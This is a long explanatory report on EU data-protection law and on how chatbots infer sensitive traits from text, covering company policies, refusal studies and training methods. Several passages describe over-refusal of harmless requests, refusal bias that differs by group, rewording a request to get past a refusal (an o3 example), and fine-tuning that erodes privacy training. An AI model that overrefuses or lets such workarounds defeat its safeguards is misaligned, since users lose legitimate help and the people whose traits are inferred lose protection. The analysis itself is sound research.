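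The exception depends on conditions in a new Article 9(5). A company must take measures to avoid collecting special category data. If it still finds such data in its training, testing or validation sets, or in the model, it must remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must instead protect the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wants a narrower exception. Its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the EU, 2026), limits the exception to "incidental and residual processing" in the development and technical operation of AI. Companies would have to erase sensitive data without undue delay, unless this is technically impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort. A recital adds that the exception should not cover sensitive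 data that a system acquires directly, or that someone provides to it, while it is in use. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the final position, agreed on 21 October, follows the same approach.

| Text | Sensitive data the AI exception would cover | Duty concerning outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | None, as there is no AI exception | An output about a listed trait needs one of the ten existing exceptions |
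| Commission, November 2025 | Data processed in developing and operating AI | Keep data that the company cannot reasonably remove out of outputs |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Incidental remnants, but not data provided in use | Keep data that the company cannot erase out of outputs, and do not process them further |
| Council position, October 2026 | Incidental remnants in training data | Keep data that the company cannot delete out of outputs and away from third parties |

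All the proposed texts deal with sensitive data that a model has retained. If a blogger wrote about her epilepsy in 2019 and a model learned this in training, a provider that discovers this has to remove the information or at least stop the model from repeating it. If a user instead pastes in a colleague's emails and the model infers from them that the colleague has epilepsy, the model may have stored nothing about the colleague that the provider could delete. Under the June draft, the emails fall outside the exception because a user provided them, and the ordinary ban in Article 9 applies to the answer.

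The Commission's wording gives providers a better argument, because "operation" of an AI system could include answering a user's question, and the proposed article does not expressly exclude text that users paste in. But a provision that requires companies to keep sensitive data out of outputs would be an odd source of permission to generate new sensitive data in them.

When a model recognises a writer, its answer may come from training or from the pasted text. To comply with Article 9(5), a provider may therefore have to restrict answers about a named person's listed traits without knowing where each answer came from.

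### Legitimate interests and the dispute over Article 88bis

The governments changed their minds about Article 88c. In April 2026 they opposed it (Agence Europe, 2026), even though the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, had accepted it in February on condition that it came with safeguards. By June, the Council's draft included a recital under which developing and deploying AI may be a legitimate interest unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. A leaked September text from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, restored the rule as an article, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the teachers' union federation ETUCE. The October position contains it as Article 88bis.

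In February, the authorities objected mainly to the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, warned that the changes would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The governments left the definition unchanged but brought back part of the idea in a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify anyone from them. Processors would always remain under the GDPR, according to Cornelißen, so an employer could not exempt a chatbot provider that acts as its processor by replacing employees' names with numbers.

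Schrems's organisation noyb calls the October agreement a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Its *AI* (2026) argues that Article 88bis would make AI processing automatically lawful, even for people who have never been an AI company's customers and for chats or posts from decades ago. noyb considers the article's references to the right to object and the controller's general duties worthless, since both apply anyway. It criticises the Commission for proposing the change without assessing its effect on fundamental rights, and expects the largest American companies to benefit most because they already hold the most data.

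The Irish presidency defends the package as a way to cut compliance costs and boost innovation while keeping high standards of privacy. In March, the industry group EAIF (2026) supported the Commission's version, arguing that legal uncertainty had led European companies to train models outside the EU, which did not help the people whose data they used. It also stressed that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned.

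On that last point the industry's reading seems better, because Article 88bis refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the weighing. noyb is more convincing when it says that the listed safeguards add little, although they may add something. Article 21 currently gives a right to object mainly where a company relies on legitimate interests or a public task. According to Cornelißen, the Council would extend this right to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. This could help users whose chats a provider processes to perform a contract with them.

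The outcome of this dispute matters less for a chatbot's guesses about someone's health, politics or sexuality. Article 88bis supplies a legal basis under Article 6, but such a guess also needs an exception under Article 9. Inferences about ordinary traits, such as age or income, would benefit more, as would inferences about moods that reveal nothing about health.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the three institutions start negotiating a final text (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In March the heads of government had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 changes concerning the GDPR and the rules on cookies and online tracking (noyb, 2026, *Ranking*). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's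 position, but noyb says Germany supported it. The German objections Rudl describes include the lack of an impact assessment for the cookie rules, so the vote does not show that Germany opposes Article 88bis.

### Who is responsible in cases A to D

The table covers only typed text, so the bans on inferring emotions and on biometric categorisation do not apply, as the Commission reads them.

| Case | GDPR | AI Act |
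|---|---|---|
| A: private user asks whether a friend is gay | Probably the chatbot's provider; the user is exempt | Nobody |
| B: recruiter asks about an applicant's politics and health | The employer; also the provider if the recruiter uses a consumer account | The employer, if the use amounts to social scoring; the provider must have feasible safeguards |
| C: manager asks who in a team is unhappy | The employer; also the provider if the manager uses a consumer account | Nobody, unless a court rejects the Commission's reading |
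| D: assistant records that its user is depressed | The company that offers the assistant | Nobody, unless it later exploits the note |

In case A, the provider is probably the only party that Article 9 binds, so the friend's protection depends on what the provider has built into the chatbot. If the user runs a downloaded model instead, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the user is still exempt and the developer is neither a controller nor a processor of the friend's messages. The friend is then protected only by any safeguards the developer trained into the model, which the user may be able to remove.

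In case B, the recruiter acts for the employer, so the employer has to justify the question under Article 9. It can't shift that responsibility to a provider that acted as its processor, though the provider may also be liable if it knew about the practice and continued to provide the service. If the recruiter used a consumer account, the provider would also have to justify its own processing of the applicant's data, and the employer would have to explain why it sent the data to the provider.

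Case C works the same way under the GDPR. If the manager uploaded recordings instead of typed messages, the employer would be liable under the AI Act. The provider would probably have done enough if it had excluded this use in its terms and instructions and did not know what the manager was doing. It could hardly claim ignorance if the employer had described its success with the method in a case study for the provider's website.

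In case D the person assessed is also the user, and the provider cannot make her responsible for an inference she never requested. The company that offers the assistant decided to give it a memory and what it may write there. If a university supplies the assistant to its students under its own contract, the university becomes the controller and the provider its processor, unless the provider also uses the notes for its own purposes. The Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would not make the note lawful, because the user supplied the drafts while the system was in use, and a note that the assistant writes on purpose is hardly an incidental remnant of training.

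## How current models respond when asked to infer a trait

The friend in case A has little protection apart from the chatbot's own behaviour, because the user who asks is exempt from the GDPR. AI companies publish two kinds of rules that apply here. Usage policies are part of the contract with users, who can lose access if they break them. Behaviour specifications describe how a company wants its models to answer, and the company trains the models accordingly. A company's usage policy can forbid users to request an inference that its model will still make.

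### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid their users

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbids users to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. It gives "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. Forum posts are social behaviour, so the rule covers writing as well as faces and voices. The rule has no exemption for private users, so the user in case A breaks it without breaching the GDPR or the AI Act.

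Taken literally, the rule would also stop a manager from drafting an appraisal with ChatGPT. OpenAI is very unlikely to intend that, because the same policies ban high-stakes actions in employment only if no human reviews them. The company can also grant exceptions to particular partners.

OpenAI bans inferring a person's emotions at work and in education, except where this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording follows Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act and doesn't mention biometric data. The manager in case C therefore breaks OpenAI's rules, although the European Commission would leave the same request outside the ban. In *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page for users in the EU, OpenAI limits the ban on inferring politics or sexual orientation to biometric data, but not the ban on inferring emotions. It adds that it has some technical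 safeguards and expects its users to obey the law.

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes Claude, bans inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation only through categorisation from biometric data, as in point (g). Its ban on emotion recognition is wider than OpenAI's because it applies in every setting and to every kind of data, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A shop that used Claude to detect anger in individual customers' emails would break this ban unless the customers had agreed to the analysis. But the ban concerns people who "build or support" emotion recognition systems or techniques, and a manager who asks one question about a team chat may not be doing that.

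Several of Anthropic's general rules also apply to text. Users may not solicit private information such as health data without permission, rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent, or break privacy law. The recruiter in case B breaches Article 9 of the GDPR and so breaks the policy too. Anyone who uses Claude to screen job applicants must also have a qualified person review its recommendations and tell the applicants that AI was involved. The policy applies less clearly to the user in case A, because the GDPR does not bind them and the policy does not specifically ban guessing a friend's sexual orientation from messages. Anthropic's archived help page *Using agents according to our usage policy* goes further and forbids using agents to build profiles of people from their protected attributes or sensitive characteristics.

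Both companies monitor use and can suspend accounts, but the friend, the applicant and the team are not parties to these contracts and will rarely know there is anything to report. Contracts offer even less protection when people can download a model, because the developer cannot suspend access to a copy that someone already has. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run a model on their own infrastructure, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

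### What OpenAI wants the model itself to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets rules for the model. In the October 2025 version, neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override rules at the highest level of authority, "root". Under one root rule, the model must refuse requests for people's private or sensitive details, even if anyone could find them online. In OpenAI's example, the model gives out a mayor's office number but not her personal one.

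Under another root rule, however, the model should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or classify text the user has supplied, even if the result would otherwise count as sensitive. It may, for instance, turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from a rearranged version.

That reason does not apply to inferences. In case A, the user has the friend's messages but does not know whether the friend is gay, so an answer would give the user new information. OpenAI also tells the model to draw only on the user's material and not to add new disallowed content, which suggests the model should decline. But a request to sort 50 posts by political leaning looks like ordinary classification, and a model could reasonably interpret the rule as allowing it.

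The October 2025 version also makes it hard for a model to consider the setting. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and never question the user to decide whether to refuse. This avoids interrogating people who have harmless reasons. However, whether inferring someone's mood is legal depends on the setting, and a manager who pastes in a team chat without explanation may look like anyone asking about a group of friends.

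OpenAI wants its models to hedge when users ask about their own health. If someone gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong, the model should give possible causes and explain when to see a doctor. It should not say flatly, "You have orthostatic hypotension." It should also avoid giving diagnoses in conversations about mental health.

OpenAI nevertheless requires some unrequested inferences about health. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The user doesn't mention suicide, but the model should treat the message as a possible sign of it and suggest a crisis line. The model should also try to recognise signs of delusions or mania. In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to detect distress more accurately. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT was already switching to a different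 model when a conversation showed signs of acute distress. Such an inference affects the reply immediately and doesn't have to leave a record, unlike the note in case D.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, the revision of 29 October 2026 changed some default behaviour and added guidance on memory and personalisation, the subjects that matter most in case D.

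ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a version of OpenAI's privacy policy in which the company says it does not process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about a consumer. This commitment binds OpenAI rather than the user or the model. It covers conclusions drawn from sensitive data, but it is less clear whether it covers a sensitive conclusion drawn from ordinary data, such as a diagnosis inferred from essay drafts.

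The table compares the main rules as they apply to writing.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Inferring sensitive traits from text | Inferring emotions from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Users | Banned | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Users | No specific ban, but general rules on private information apply | Banned in every setting for emotion recognition systems and techniques, with exceptions |
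| OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025 | The model | Decline requests for sensitive information, but classify text that the user supplies | Notice signs of distress in the user, without a diagnosis |

### How often models decline

In 2023, Staab and colleagues asked models to infer traits of Reddit users and found that they rarely refused. OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama-2 refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7%. Many of the PaLM 2 refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter meant for other content may have caused them. The test left out the traits on the Article 9 list, so it does not show whether these models would have refused to guess someone's religion or sexual orientation.

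Later experiments on accuracy set an upper limit on refusals, provided that refusals were counted as wrong answers. In tests by Du and colleagues with the same prompt, GPT-5 correctly inferred the sex of SynthPAI's invented authors 93.2% of the time, so it declined at most 6.8% of those questions. In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of the comments by prolific Reddit users, so it declined at most 31%. Anthropic forbids users to unmask pseudonymous writers in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, but a model that receives only a comment and a question cannot detect that purpose.

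GPT-4o also inferred political opinions, which are on the Article 9 list. When Lee and colleagues gave it writing by Americans, it assigned the writers to parties. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and newer models may respond differently.

All these researchers wrote their prompts to obtain an answer, so a person who asks a plain question in a consumer app may see more refusals. Rewording a request can get past a refusal, so a refusal rate depends on the prompts as well as the model.

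OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations, each with a note on what would count as a compliant answer. GPT-5 Thinking scored every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and they counted a median score of 6 or 7 as compliant.

| Model | Answers that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
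| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

The top score went to the model that also did the grading, which may have favoured its own answers. More importantly, the 596 conversations cover 225 points, fewer than three conversations per point on average, so the results cannot show how reliably a model declines to infer a trait. Guo and Wolfe call their test a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. They also left out trick prompts and weighted all conversations equally, so 87% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT behaves as intended in daily use.

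Models may respond differently when people ask about themselves than when they ask about strangers. In tests by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, three small open models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when users asked questions such as "What is my race?" Larger models label strangers much more readily, but the comparison is loose because the models and traits were different. The 2% figure also doesn't show whether the other responses were refusals, "I can't tell" or wrong guesses. A fair comparison would ask the same model the same question about the same text and change only who is asking.

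### Refusals that depend on the group

A model may also decline more often for some groups than for others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with requests for harmful content, such as a blog post claiming that Pakistanis do not deserve good education and health care. They wrote 800 templates and filled in each one with 41 different groups in turn, so requests from the same template differed only in the group. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and sorted the answers into refusals, partial refusals (the model complies but adds a disclaimer or objection) and full compliance.

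All the models refused requests about Jews or Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. For every model, Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among those with the fewest. Every model complied most often with requests about heterosexual people. For gender, Gemini and Llama complied least often with requests about transgender men and women, but GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference.

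Khorramrouz and Levy did not ask the models to infer anything, and all three models are old by now. Still, the same pattern in trait inference would have an awkward consequence, because a refusal that depends on the model's guess gives the guess away. Suppose that a chatbot declines to discuss an author's sexual orientation 60% of the time if the author is gay and 20% of the time if not. With a base rate of 5%, a user who gets a refusal can work out

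P(gay | refusal) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 14%

The refusal has nearly tripled the probability that the person has the trait. If the user already put it at 20%, it rises to 43%. To avoid this, a model has to decline equally often whatever the text suggests about the person.

### What a sound test would contain

A test of whether models refuse to infer traits, like a test of accuracy, needs texts by real, consenting people who have privately reported their traits. But it should also include texts that disclose the trait, along with some that only hint at it and some that contain no sign of it, because a model might refuse to infer a trait from hints but repeat one that the writer disclosed, or the reverse.

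Researchers could then ask about each text while posing as its author, as a friend and as an employer, and record whether the model declines, hedges or answers plainly. Comparing authors who have a trait with authors who do not would show whether refusals reveal the trait. With 200 authors in a group, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like the one between 60% and 20%. Groups of equal size are enough for this comparison, but researchers need to restore realistic base rates when they judge the answers a model does give.

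The test also needs harmless requests that touch on the same traits, to measure over-refusal. For example, a woman might want help shortening a wedding speech for her brother and his husband, a patient might want a summary of his own symptom diary, and a student might ask which party's programme an anonymous leaflet resembles. Researchers should vary the groups in these requests too, because a model that is overcautious about sexual orientation might refuse to help with a speech for two grooms but agree to help with the same speech for a bride and groom.

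A model's refusal rate on invasive requests means little without its refusal rate on these harmless ones. For example, one chatbot might decline 95% of invasive requests and 40% of harmless ones, while another declines 85% and 5%. If users send 20 harmless requests for every invasive one, then for every 100 invasive requests, the first chatbot declines 10 more invasive requests than the second, but also 700 more harmless ones.

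## Training a model to decline or hedge

Developers can train a model to decline requests like those in cases A to C, or to hedge its answers. OpenAI published a clear example in 2024, when it prepared GPT-4o for spoken conversations with ChatGPT. Users could ask the model about a speaker as well as a text, so OpenAI had to decide which questions about speakers the model should answer.

### Refusing or hedging, depending on the evidence

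The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report for the model, distinguishes two types of guess about a speaker. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that nobody could reach from the audio alone, such as one about the speaker's race, occupation, religion, politics, intelligence, sexual preference or criminal history. A sensitive trait attribution is a conclusion that the audio could plausibly support, such as one about the speaker's accent or nationality.

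OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge when it attributes a sensitive trait. The model should refuse to assess a speaker's intelligence. If a user asks about a speaker's accent, it should answer with something like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." This hedge includes the evidence but no probability.

An early version of the model responded correctly 60% of the time, and the released version 84%. Because the score combines both types of request, it doesn't show whether the errors were guesses about people's religion or refusals to name an accent. OpenAI did separate the two kinds of mistake when it tested whether the model would recognise a speaker by voice. Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to harmless requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%.

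OpenAI created many of these voice tests by converting written questions into computer-generated speech, and it warns that such recordings may lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real conversations. The scores are even weaker evidence about a friend's typed messages.

OpenAI's two categories also don't fit writing very well. OpenAI treats politics as ungrounded because a voice doesn't reveal which party someone supports, but a text often contains evidence of this. GPT-4o did better than chance when Lee and colleagues gave it writers' comments and required it to choose each writer's party. A rule based only on the evidence would have the model hedge about a writer's politics, and answer plainly about a man's sexual orientation if he mentions his husband. But whether Article 9 of the GDPR applies depends on the trait. A rule for inferences from text therefore has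 to depend on the strength of the evidence, the trait and whose trait it is.

OpenAI has published less about hedging since then. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) extended the definition of an ungrounded inference to conclusions that an image or text does not justify, but its examples still concern photographs, such as asking what job the woman in a picture has. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for its newer voice models, mentions sensitive traits only as a subject for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

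| Model | What OpenAI tested | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Refusing or hedging guesses about a speaker | 84% |
| o3 (2025) | Refusing ungrounded inferences | 99%, or 92% with adversarial prompts |
| o4-mini (2025) | Refusing ungrounded inferences | 95%, or 81% with adversarial prompts |
| GPT-Live-1 (2026) | Sensitive traits, by red teaming | No separate score |

GPT-Live-1 scored 96% for "personal data" on difficult requests from real users, but such requests do not necessarily involve inference. None of the three system cards shows how often a model refuses or hedges when a user pastes in someone's writing and asks about that person's health or politics.

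### From a written rule to a trained response

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle requests that raise safety concerns, including privacy. Training starts with a written rule for each category that defines which answers are unsafe. A rule for trait inference might bar the model from stating or implying a guess about the health, religion, politics or sexual orientation of an identifiable person other than the user, unless the text states that trait. It might also require the model to help with whatever made the user ask.

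OpenAI then needs example requests with good answers. It adds the rule to each request and has a reasoning model consult the rule, write out its reasoning and answer. The model can answer directly, give a limited answer that stays within the rule, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Another model checks the answers against the rule and discards the unsafe ones.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the original requests without the rule and learns to reproduce the example reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to the rule, the model learns to apply the rule even when the prompt does not include it.

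The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers requests, a grader scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues use two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and multiply them:

r = h × s

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose that a user asks whether a friend is gay, as in case A, and a grader gives these invented scores:

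| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, almost certainly." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Declines, and offers advice on talking to the friend | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "Perhaps, but these messages are weak evidence." | 0.8 | *s* | 0.8 × *s* |

Training favours helpful refusals over bare ones, which earn little reward. A hedged guess earns more than a helpful refusal only if its safety score is above 0.75 (0.6 / 0.8). Whether a model should decline or hedge therefore depends on how unsafe a hedged guess is under the written rule, not on the reward formula alone.

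OpenAI previously trained models to comply or refuse based on the request alone. Yuan and colleagues found this method brittle. OpenAI's o3 refused a bluntly worded question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge but answered the same question in technical language. The method would have the same weakness for trait inference. A model that refuses to say whether a colleague is ill might still list likely reasons for her absences. A grader that scores the answer can penalise a diagnosis however the user phrased the question.

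Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled comparison, it made answers safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and made little difference to safety otherwise. More than half of the requests concerned crime and similar wrongdoing, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the method affects guesses at personal traits.

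Later training can also undo a model's training to decline or hedge. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even benign fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging what information to share. Some of its experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and a single pass through the new data. A company that customises a model to write friendlier recruitment emails should therefore test whether the model still declines to guess applicants' health.

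### Training a model to judge the context

A model can't use a list of forbidden topics to decide when sharing information is appropriate, because the same diagnosis belongs in a letter to a patient's doctor but not in one to her landlord. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether sharing is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. On this theory, the recruiter in case B acts wrongly even if the applicant's posts are public, because the applicant wrote them for other forum members, not for an employer.

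Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes a way to train models on this idea, called CI-RL. GPT-4 wrote several hundred artificial tasks, each with some details that the task required and others that would be inappropriate to share. For an event booking, for example, a model has to give the name, the date and the number of guests, but not the person's finances or medical history. The model sees all the details mixed together, without labels. After it completes the task, a program searches the answer for keywords and calculates

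R = (required details included / all required details) − (restricted details included / all restricted details)

An email that includes three of four required details and one of two restricted ones scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An email that includes all of the details or none of them scores 0, so the model can score above 0 only by choosing which details to share.

After training on 590 tasks, the share of answers with all the required details and no restricted ones rose from 30% to 48% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and from 24% to 73% for Mistral-7B. However, the test had only 73 tasks, and GPT-4 wrote both the training and test tasks.

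Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports more mixed results on PrivacyLens, a separate test of whether AI agents leak sensitive details in emails and messages. Training reduced Qwen's leakage rate from 50% to 34% without making it less helpful. Training also reduced Mistral's leakage rate, from 48% to 31%, and its helpfulness went from 1.78 to 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 3. Instructing Mistral to reason about the context, without training, reduced leakage slightly more, to 29%, but lowered helpfulness to 1.17. Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 18% of cases before training and 18.5% afterwards.

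Keywords are a crude measure of what people consider private. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to compare pairs of responses by AI agents, mark whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explain their judgements in writing. Tamber and colleagues then trained small open models with three kinds of reward. The table shows the results for one of them, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, as percentages of its responses.

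| Training | Leaked something | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| Keyword reward, as in CI-RL | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Grader trained on people's preferences and leak labels | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| Grader that reads people's comments on similar responses | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

The first two rewards made the model leak less but omit more, the same trade-off as when a model refuses more invasive requests but also more harmless ones. The grader that read people's comments avoided this trade-off. Even so, only a third of the model's responses neither leaked nor omitted anything, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5 without this training.

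In about one comparison in five, participants disagreed about whether a response leaked something, so a model has no single shared standard to learn. One alternative is to train on the law. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, based their reward on the GDPR, the AI Act and the American health privacy law HIPAA, and report an 8.58% gain in accuracy on safety and privacy benchmarks. But a model that judges cases correctly may still not show restraint. According to Tamber and colleagues, earlier work with PrivacyLens found a gap between the privacy norms models could state and what they did when carrying out a user's instructions.

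Most of this training teaches a model not to disclose a fact it already has. In case A, the model has no such fact and would have to draw the conclusion itself. The two problems overlap when a model's answer lets someone else draw the conclusion. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants memories that pointed to a user's illness, religion or financial trouble, then had them reply to routine messages, such as ones about hotel bookings. Another model tried to guess the trait from the replies alone.

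When instructed to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the trait in its replies. But the other model, given three guesses per reply, identified the trait from at least one of five replies in about 25% of cases, after Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate for replies written without the sensitive memories. For Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, the figure was about 16%. In one example, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies suggests that the guest has diabetes. A reward that only checked for the word "diabetes" would not penalise this request. To train a model not to reveal traits, a developer therefore has to penalise hints as well as plain statements.

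### Rewriting the text first

Writers can also try to remove the clues before a model sees their text. Staab and colleagues, who ran the Reddit experiment, later designed an anonymiser in which one model tries to infer the author's traits and explains its reasoning, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the process repeats. It can deal with clues that contain no names. For example, one test comment in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) mentions vending machines built into apartment walls, which suggests that the writer lives in Tokyo.

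Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, compare this anonymiser with their own method, TRACE, which also gives the rewriting model a list of the words that received most weight when a model made its inference. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o then inferred the right trait from two sets of invented comments. The eight traits are the same as in the Reddit experiment, so none is on the Article 9 list.

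| Text that GPT-4o received | Synthetic comments | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| Staab and colleagues' method, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 39.1 | 45.9 |
| TRACE, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 28.4 | 40.7 |
| Staab and colleagues' method, rewritten by GPT-4o | 25.7 | 41.9 |
| TRACE, rewritten by GPT-4o | 26.7 | 33.9 |

The choice of rewriting model mattered about as much as the method. TRACE did clearly better with the weaker model, but with GPT-4o the older method did slightly better on the first set of comments. Rewriting also reduced the text's quality somewhat. With GPT-3.5, a model that judged meaning, readability and invented details scored TRACE's versions 81 out of 100 and the older method's 92.

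TRACE reduced Llama-2-13B's accuracy at guessing location from 74% to 7%, but at guessing gender only from 79% to 53%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time if men and women were equally common, so the rewritten comments may reveal very little about gender, although Yan and colleagues present it as a trait that rewriting can't fully protect.

The same researchers also found that adding a short piece of text to a comment can make a model refuse to analyse it. With both methods, accuracy fell below 5% on the open models they tested, though one model needed a variant that pushes it towards a wrong answer. Tuning the added text requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI do not fully provide. Someone can also still guess at random after a refusal, and when the researchers counted such guesses, the success rate was about 13% to 16%.

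Only the author can rewrite a text, and only before sending it. The friend in case A and the team in case C have already sent their messages, and nobody can be expected to run every message to a colleague through an anonymiser. In case D, rewriting would change the essay that the user wants help with. Rewriting suits people about to publish under a pseudonym, but most other people depend on how the model responds.

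### Possible answers in cases A to D

In case A, the model should decline to guess and help with the likely reason for the question. It could answer:

> I won't guess whether your friend is gay. I can help if you'd like to make it easier for him to talk to you about personal things, or if you're wondering whether to tell him how you feel.

The model should give this answer whatever the messages contain, because a refusal that depended on them would reveal its guess.

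The recruiter in case B wants to find a suitable employee, and the model can help with that:

> I can't assess this applicant's politics or health from these posts, and neither should influence your decision. If you send me the job description and the application, I can compare them and draft interview questions about the skills you need.

In case C, the manager may have a good reason to worry about the team, but the model shouldn't name anyone:

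> I won't pick out individuals, because the tone of someone's messages is a poor guide to how they feel. I can write a short anonymous survey about workload and morale, or suggest questions for your one-to-one meetings.

Even if a summary of the team's complaints leaves out names, everyone in a team of five may know who complained about the new shift pattern, and the chat may still contain sensitive information. A survey lets employees decide what to tell their manager.

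In case D, there is no question to decline. The assistant should help with the essay and store nothing about depression. If some passages suggest that the writer is in distress, it can ask instead of drawing a conclusion:

> The second paragraph makes your point better than the first, so I'd start with it. A few lines are about feeling hopeless. If they describe how you feel and you'd like to talk about it, we can do that too.

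This answer points to particular lines and lets the user interpret them. An essay about a character's grief will need no further discussion.

### Problems with hedging

Hedging is often more useful than declining, because a hedged answer explains what the evidence shows. But hedging doesn't avoid the Article 9 ban. The CJEU has held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, so a statement that a friend "may be gay, but the evidence is weak" still concerns the friend's sexual orientation.

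A model can explain why messages are poor evidence without saying anything about the friend, provided it gives every user the same explanation. If the explanation gets more or less cautious depending on the messages, it amounts to a guess about the friend. Declining is therefore safer for the listed traits of an identifiable living person other than the user. Hedging suits questions about less sensitive traits, such as which region a dialect comes from, and about fictional or long-dead people, to whom the GDPR doesn't apply.

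Confidence ratings show honest users how reliable a guess is, but they also help people who want to build profiles. Suppose a model guesses the politics of 1,000 people, and is 90% sure of 200 guesses and 55% sure of the other 800. If its confidence is well calibrated, about 620 guesses (62%) are right. Someone who can see the ratings can keep only the 200 stronger guesses, about 90% of which are right. Lee and colleagues' method of combining only the most confident guesses about a person uses the same information.

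The problem is worse when software returns scores automatically. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that return a choice together with a score for each option, using cases about deliveries, equipment and IT faults. In one test, the options were sixteen possible causes of a problem and "withhold", and the models were instructed to withhold the cause. One model, Sage, chose "withhold" in 99% of cases, but among the sixteen causes it almost always gave the right one the highest score. Depending on the model, between 92% and nearly 100% of responses revealed the cause through the choice or the scores.

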